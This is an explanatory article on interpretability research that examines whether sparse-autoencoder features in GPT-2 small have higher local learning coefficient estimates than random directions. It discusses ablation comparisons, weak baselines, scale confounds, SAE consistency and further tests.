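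Replacing the loss L with log(1 + L) preserves the true coefficient but can change the estimate, which is nβ times the average sampled loss. The size of the change depends on nβ. If the 213 sequences count as the examples and β has its usual value of 1/log n, nβ is about 40. An estimate of 60 then corresponds to an average logged loss of 1.5, at which L and log(1 + L) are very different. If the 6,816 tokens count as the examples, nβ is about 770 and the same estimate corresponds to an average of 0.08, at which L and log(1 + L) are nearly equal.

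If the volume law holds at every tolerance and the pull towards the trained weights is negligible, true coefficients of 20 and 60 would give estimates of about 20 and 62 at nβ = 1,000, and about 22 and 92 at nβ = 100. The logarithm could therefore exaggerate a difference between features and random directions, but under these assumptions it wouldn't reverse their order.

### SAE features have higher coefficients

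To measure how well the estimates separate the two groups, Dabbah and Boag chose a single threshold and classified every direction above it as an SAE feature. (This is separate from the threshold on a feature's value.) The error rate of the best such threshold is

δ = ½ × (1 − max |P(x) − Q(x)|)

where P(x) and Q(x) are the fractions of SAE features and random directions with an estimate of at most x. If the groups don't overlap at all, δ is zero. If their distributions are identical, it is 50 per cent.

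| Version | SAE features, mean (standard deviation) | Random directions, mean (standard deviation) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 60.67 (15.24) | 21.90 (2.51) | 0.4% |
| Behavioral | 52.74 (2.66) | 47.80 (1.26) | 8.5% |

A higher coefficient means a less flat basin. According to the functional estimates, keeping an SAE feature's value fixed leaves the weights less freedom to change than keeping the projection onto a random direction fixed. This is the opposite of what one would expect if real features were distinguished by especially flat basins.

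The functional version separates SAE features from random directions much better than the behavioral version does. Its mean is 2.8 times as high for SAE features as for random directions, whereas the behavioral means differ by only 10 per cent. The functional values also vary more across SAE features, with a standard deviation six times that of the random directions. Dabbah and Boag note some outliers, which they had not yet analysed.

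If both groups were normally distributed with the reported means and standard deviations, the best thresholds would have error rates of about 1.1 per cent for the functional version and 9.5 per cent for the behavioral one. The observed rates are slightly lower, so they don't depend on a few extreme values increasing the difference between the means.

Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates for attention heads more than the values. If the same caution applies here, the results support the claim that SAE features have higher coefficients, but not that they constrain 2.8 times as many directions in parameter space. The functional mean of 60.67 also can't be compared with the behavioral mean of 52.74, because the two versions use different losses and sampler settings.

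### Ablation separates them almost as well

Dabbah and Boag compared each direction's FT-LLC with the effect of ablating that direction. They ablated it by setting its value to zero or to its mean over the dataset, then measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. They averaged the divergence over either all the data or the *k* data points where the direction was most active, for various values of *k*.

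Using only the strongest activations gave much better separation. This makes sense for a feature that is usually absent, since replacing a value already close to the mean has little effect. The best version replaced the value with its mean, averaged over the 16 strongest activations, and had an error rate of 1 per cent. Replacing the value with zero did considerably worse on this measure.

They also measured whether an ablation has a few large effects or many small ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a similar measure. For an ablation at one token, it collects the changes in the scores of every possible next token, at that position and later ones, after subtracting the median change at each position. It then computes

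(sum of absolute changes)² / (sum of squared changes)

which is roughly the number of scores affected. If one of four scores changes by 4 and the others don't change, the result is 1. If all four change by 1, the result is 4. Dividing by the total number of scores gives a fraction, and a lower fraction means sparser effects.

At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports fractions of 10 to 14 per cent for SAE features and 60 per cent for individual coordinates of the residual stream. A random vector of scores would have a fraction of about 64 per cent. Dabbah and Boag used the square root of this kind of fraction. Their best version, which set the feature's value to zero and averaged over the eight strongest activations, had an error rate of 4.6 per cent.

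| Measure | Error rate | Errors among 1,000 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Functional FT-LLC | 0.4% | 4 |
| KL divergence after mean ablation, 16 strongest activations | 1% | 10 |
| Sparsity of effects after zero ablation, 8 strongest activations | 4.6% | 46 |
| Behavioral FT-LLC | 8.5% | 85 |

The difference between 4 and 10 errors is too small to rank the functional FT-LLC above ablation. If both methods had a true error rate of 0.7 per cent, each would make 7 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so results of 4 and 10 would not be surprising. Dabbah and Boag say that 4 errors are too few for a good estimate and describe the two methods as comparable.

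They also chose each threshold using the same 1,000 directions on which they counted the errors, which makes the error rates slightly lower than they would be on new directions. This can't explain the overall separation between the two groups, because with 500 directions in each and no real difference between them, the best threshold would typically have an error rate of about 47 per cent. But it could easily affect the comparison between the two methods when one makes 4 errors and the other makes 10.

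The ablation result is also the best of several combinations of replacement value and number of activations, and the functional result depends on hand-picked sampler settings. A fairer comparison would make all of these choices on one set of directions and count errors on another. Ablation is simpler, because it needs no sampling and only a few runs of the network per direction.

### Checking for activation sparsity

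The functional version uses a threshold, so its estimate could depend on how often a direction exceeds that threshold. If a direction never exceeded it, the loss would be zero for small changes in the weights, however the network computed that direction. Dabbah and Boag therefore compared how often the thresholded value was zero for SAE features and for random directions.

They also made this comparison for whole sequences, because the functional loss treats all the tokens of a sequence as a unit. For each sequence, they computed the norm of its thresholded values, which is zero only if every value is zero. The results for tokens and sequences can differ greatly. If each of a direction's values independently had a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, the thresholded value would be zero on 95 per cent of tokens, but the norm would be zero for only 19 per cent of 32-token sequences.

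Dabbah and Boag present these checks as graphs and give no error rates. They conclude that the statistics of a feature's activations can't fully explain how well the functional FT-LLC separates the groups. The checks are weaker evidence than a comparison between SAE features and random directions that exceed the threshold equally often.

### How closely the two best measures agree

Among SAE features, the functional FT-LLC had a moderate correlation of 0.47 with the best ablation measure, so features whose values were more sensitive to changes in earlier weights tended to have larger effects on the output when ablated. The definitions don't guarantee this relationship, because the functional FT-LLC depends only on computation before layer 9 and the ablation effect depends on computation after it.

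The correlation among random directions was 0.38. It seemed to come mostly from directions that scored unusually high on both measures, closer to SAE features. When Dabbah and Boag looked only at random directions below the median on the measures, the correlation nearly disappeared. Part of that drop is expected, because restricting the range of two measures usually weakens their correlation. If the measures followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.38, the correlation among directions below both medians would be about 0.18. The rest of the drop is consistent with a minority of unusual directions producing most of the correlation.

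## What could explain the separation, and which tests are missing

Dabbah and Boag had no theory predicting that SAE features would have higher coefficients. The network may use more weights for a feature than for an arbitrary direction. Alternatively, activations may be larger along SAE directions, which can raise an estimate even when the true coefficients are equal.

### Two opposite predictions

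A commenter on the post argued that random directions might well score higher. An activation is roughly a sum of many features, so its projection onto a random direction contains a little of each. Changing the weights that compute any of those features changes the projection, while a single feature stays the same as long as its own circuit is intact.

For example, suppose an activation space has 100 features at right angles, and the network computes each with ten weights of its own. If the loss rises quadratically in each weight, a feature's coefficient is 5. A random direction overlaps with all 100 features, so its value depends on all 1,000 weights and its coefficient is 500. The random direction's estimate is still higher with the sampler's cutoff. With nβ = 1,000, γ = 100 and a curvature of 1 for every weight, the estimate for a feature is about 4.5. A typical random direction depends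 on 100 times as many weights, each with a curvature 100 times smaller, so its estimate is about 45 if changes in different features are uncorrelated.

Dabbah and Boag replied with a different model. Many directions might each have their own circuit, and correlations between features might give every direction, including random ones, some "background noise" of influence from other circuits. A feature's coefficient would then be this background plus its own circuit's contribution, so features would score higher than random directions. They consider their results some evidence for models of this kind, but say that more research is needed.

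The background model is more plausible for estimates than for exact coefficients. A random direction is almost never exactly perpendicular to a feature, so it depends at least weakly on the weights that compute that feature. This weak dependence contributes in full to the exact coefficient, unless changes in several features cancel on every input, but it may not show up in an estimate. The experiment therefore supports the background model only as an explanation of the sampler's estimates, and other explanations predict the same order.

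### Are random directions too easy to beat?

Another reader expected random directions to be a weak baseline, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along ten of 768 perpendicular axes and 1 along the rest. Along a random direction, their standard deviation would be about 1.5. SAE training rewards directions that help to reconstruct activations, so it probably favours directions along which activations vary a lot. Any measure that depends on this variation would then separate SAE directions from random ones, even if the SAE directions had no special role in the network.

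Readers suggested two harder baselines, an average of several SAE features, which stays in the same part of activation space without being a feature itself, and a direction towards another activation. A third option is a random direction drawn with the same covariance as real activations, so that it tends to lie in the same parts of the space.

Researchers have tried such baselines in related experiments that move an activation and measure how much the output changes. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, found that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving towards a random point with matched covariance. But moving towards either point also subtracts the original activation, and Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that this subtraction increases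 the effect. They avoided the subtraction by moving along the difference between two other activations, either real or randomly generated with the same covariance.

They then moved activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions over about 2 million tokens. Covariance-matched directions and SAE features both had larger effects than ordinary random directions. Differences between real activations had almost the same effect as covariance-matched directions. How SAE features compared with covariance-matched directions depended on the type of SAE and on how many features it used per token. SAEs that used fewer features per token had features with larger effects.

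A better baseline also weakened an earlier finding about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Gurnee called SAE errors pathological because replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the predictions much more than moving it the same distance in an ordinary random direction. Lee and Heimersheim found that covariance-matched directions generally had effects closer to those of SAE errors, although this varied between layers.

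Other experiments suggest that covariance doesn't explain everything. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, measured how steeply GPT-2's loss changes at the original activation. From layer 3 onwards, the loss changed more steeply along differences between real activations than along covariance-matched directions. These results may differ from Lee and Heimersheim's because a slope describes small changes, while Lee and Heimersheim moved activations by up to 101 units, more than the average distance between two activations (about 82).

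Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from SAE features. They moved real activations at layer 1 towards various targets in steps of 0.5 and recorded the step at which the final layer's activations changed fastest. A lower number means that the model responded sooner:

| Target | Average step |
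|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| SAE features with matched strengths, activation frequencies and angles | 43.5 |
| SAE features with matched strengths and activation frequencies | 49.6 |
| Random point with matched covariance | 52.5 |

Combinations of SAE features resembled real activations more closely than covariance-matched points did, especially when the angles between the features were realistic. Matching the angles helped partly because it put the targets closer to the starting point. A mixture of SAE features would be a demanding baseline for the FT-LLC, but an arbitrary mixture might not resemble anything the model produces.

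These experiments all measure how later layers respond. They show that ordinary random directions are a weak baseline for ablation, and probably for the behavioral FT-LLC. The functional FT-LLC does not involve later layers, so its baseline needs a separate test.

### Larger activations can raise the estimate

If the values along one direction are c times as large as those along another, but otherwise respond to the weights in the same way, the functional loss is c² times as large. This factor raises the estimate but leaves λ unchanged. The threshold on a feature's value doesn't prevent this, because it is one standard deviation, which grows with the values. Scaling every direction to length one doesn't either, because it leaves the activations unchanged.

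The claim that this happened in GPT-2 is an inference from the estimator's formula, but a two-layer linear network shows that it can happen. The network takes ten independent inputs of variance one, and each layer multiplies by the same diagonal matrix. The first diagonal entry is 0.316 and the others are 0.1, so the network multiplies the first input by about 0.1 and each of the others by 0.01.

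The projection of the output onto any direction is a weighted sum of the ten inputs, and the network's weights can change all ten coefficients of this sum independently. The exact λ is therefore 5 for every direction. With nβ = 1,000, γ = 100 and no threshold, the quadratic formula gives different estimates:

| Direction | Standard deviation of its value | True λ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 0.1 | 5 | 3.5 |
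| Typical random direction | 0.033 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Any other output | 0.01 | 5 | 1.6 |

If SAE directions resembled the first output, they would score well above random directions without placing any more constraints on the weights.

A modest difference in scale could explain the GPT-2 result. Suppose the pull towards the trained weights mostly determines where the sampler goes, so that it visits similar weights for every direction. To produce the whole gap in the functional scores, typical changes in value would then have to be about 1.7 times as large for SAE features as for random directions if each token counts as an example, or about 2.2 times as large if each sequence does. At the other extreme, if all the relevant curvatures were far above the cutoff, scale would make almost no difference.

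The shape of the distribution could add to the effect, even if the standard deviations were equal. Suppose a feature has the value 10 on 1 per cent of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation is about 1, and values above the threshold account for all of the sum of its squares. For a normally distributed projection with mean zero and the same standard deviation, they account for only about 40 per cent. If a change in the weights alters all values by the same percentage, the feature's functional loss is about 2.5 times the projection's. Dabbah and Boag compared how often values exceeded the threshold, but this effect also depends on how large those values are.

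Two points weaken the scale explanation. Equal random changes to the weights that write directly into the residual stream move its projection onto every unit direction by the same amount on average, so the difference would have to come mostly from earlier weights, whose effects pass through other matrices before reaching layer 9. The behavioral scores also differed by only 10 per cent, although Lee and Heimersheim's results suggest that later layers respond more to SAE directions than to ordinary random ones. Scale could still explain both results if the behavioral estimates were less sensitive to it, for instance because more of their curvatures were above the cutoff.

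### What the logarithm preserves

Replacing each loss L with log(1 + L), as Dabbah and Boag did, doesn't remove the estimates' dependence on scale. Multiplying the changes in value by c turns L into c²L. When the loss is small, log(1 + c²L) is close to c²L, so scale matters as much as before. When the loss is large, log(1 + c²L) is close to log L + log c². The constant log c² doesn't affect where the sampler goes, but it raises the estimate by nβ·log c², or about 55 when nβ = 40 and the changes in value are doubled.

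Taking the logarithm can also make the loss too weak to keep the sampler near the trained weights. Under the volume law, the density of parameter settings with loss L grows as L^(λ−1). The ordinary loss weights these settings by exp(−nβL), which eventually shrinks faster than L^(λ−1) grows. The logged loss weights them by (1 + L)^(−nβ), which shrinks only as a power of L. If λ is larger than nβ and the volume law holds at every loss, settings with very high losses dominate, and only the pull towards the trained weights stops the sampler from drifting away.

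A coefficient of 60 would fall in this regime if sequences count as examples, but not if tokens do. If sequences count, the estimate would depend mainly on γ. Repeating the estimates with several values of γ would show whether this happened.

### How much do SAE features reveal about the network?

Even a perfect comparison between SAE features and random directions would be hard to interpret if SAEs don't recover the features that the network uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same activations of Pythia-160M, changing only the random starting weights. They paired up the two SAEs' features and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features, and the figure was 30 per cent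 for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of each SAE's features appeared in none of the others, though some of these features were easy to interpret.

These SAEs used the TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. SAEs that penalise the sum of the feature strengths were more consistent. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that smaller SAEs of this kind shared over 90 per cent of their features. The directions used in the FT-LLC experiment may therefore be more reproducible than the lowest figures suggest.

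Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that the right training choices can make TopK SAEs consistent too. They report an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched features on language model activations. This doesn't necessarily contradict Paulo and Belrose, because an average doesn't determine how many pairs pass a cutoff. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the 0.7 cutoff.

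The variation between SAEs could help test one of Dabbah and Boag's explanations for the correlation between FT-LLC and ablation. They suggest that SAE features approximate the network's true features with varying accuracy, and that better approximations score higher on both measures. If so, features that several SAEs find should have higher FT-LLCs than features that only one SAE finds, at least among features that are active equally often.

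Their other explanation is that the network uses more of its weights to compute features that matter more to its output. This predicts high scores for the SAEs of Olmo and colleagues, which use gradients to favour influential features. On average, adding a direction from one of these SAEs raised the probability of its associated tokens more than five times as much as adding one from an ordinary TopK SAE.

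A more basic concern is that SAEs find interpretable features even in untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe each sampled feature, then scored how well the description identified the tokens on which the feature was active. The scores were often similar for trained and random networks, particularly for the larger models. When they gave the same token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

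Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high interpretability score doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found something the network learned to compute.

The same control would work for the FT-LLC, because the functional and behavioral losses don't require trained weights. One could train an SAE on a randomly initialized GPT-2 and compare its directions with random ones. If the two groups separated as clearly as they do in the trained model, learned circuits could not be the reason.

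Some features may also need more than one direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) argues that standard SAEs split such features into many nearly parallel directions. For example, a network might represent days of the week as points on a circle, and an SAE could cover the circle with dozens of directions, each responding to a small arc. Several high FT-LLCs could then come from the same feature, and an average of neighbouring SAE directions could score as high as any single direction. A baseline of averaged features should therefore combine unrelated features.

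### Agreement with susceptibility clusters

Susceptibilities can be used to look for structure without starting from directions in activation space. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used them to study Pythia-14M. The researchers took 780,000 tokens with their preceding contexts and sampled parameters around the trained weights with a form of SGLD. For each token, they calculated how fluctuations in each attention head's behaviour varied with the loss on that token. This gave each token a list of numbers, one per head, and tokens with similar lists formed 510 clusters.

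The clusters often reflected a token's function. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those used for text formatting, while "will", "must" and "should" shared a cluster when they followed a subject. The clusters remained recognisable when Gordon and colleagues recalculated the susceptibilities with larger models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

They then looked for SAE features that were unusually active on one cluster's tokens but not on other clusters' tokens, and found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8 per cent). The SAEs came from a different model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M, which may have affected the match rate. Gordon and colleagues also caution that each token belongs to only one cluster but usually activates several SAE features, so clusters and features need not correspond one to one.

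The agreement is some evidence that sampling parameters and decomposing activations can find the same patterns. Gordon and colleagues standardised the susceptibilities for each head before clustering, which avoids one form of the scale problem. But both models learned from the same text, and in Gordon and colleagues' theory, clusters come partly from patterns in that text. Since SAEs trained on random networks also pick out particular tokens, some matches might occur without any shared learned structure. Calculating the match rate with SAEs trained on a randomly initialised Pythia-70M would show how many, especially among clusters that depend on context.

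### Tests that could decide between the explanations

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the FT-LLC experiment. Dabbah and Boag had planned to test other models, layers and SAEs, and agreed with a reader that it was a good idea to compare their estimates with a count of zero Hessian eigenvalues.

**Networks with known coefficients.** The same reader had asked for toy networks where the right answer could be calculated in advance. The two-layer linear network is one candidate, because all its directions have the same λ, so any separation must come from the estimator. A network that computes each feature with separate weights would test the case where random directions should score higher. Both tests should use the same threshold, logarithm and sampler settings as the original experiment.

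One missing test is whether the trace of the functional loss's curvature at the trained weights separates SAE features from random directions as well as the FT-LLC does. If it did, the sampling would add nothing to the comparison. Without the threshold, this curvature can be calculated from gradients alone. For a direction d, the trace is dᵀMd, where M is a 768 × 768 matrix whose entry for two coordinates of the residual stream is twice the average dot product of their gradients with respect to the weights. Once M is computed, getting the trace for any direction is almost instant. The trace could plausibly match the FT-LLC here, because Ji and colleagues' LLC estimates ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did.

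The matrix's leading eigenvectors would also be a strict control, because they have the highest traces of any directions, whether or not they correspond to features. If they had higher FT-LLCs than SAE features, a high FT-LLC would not be enough to identify a feature.

The simplest scale-matched control divides each direction's values by their standard deviation and compares SAE features with random directions that have a similar distribution above the threshold. Another control varies nβ. With the ordinary loss and a fixed γ, multiplying the loss by c² has the same effect on the estimate as multiplying nβ by c². If the groups differed only in scale, plotting their estimates against nβ on a logarithmic axis would therefore give two curves of the same shape, one shifted sideways.

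Dabbah and Boag note that layer 9 is close to the end of GPT-2 small, which may affect how features compare with random directions. A reader asked whether features that only represent input tokens would have low FT-LLCs, since they need little earlier computation. If dedicated circuits explain the scores, these token features should score lower than features that depend on context, even when their activations are equally large. Heap and colleagues' measure of how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens could help sort features for this comparison.
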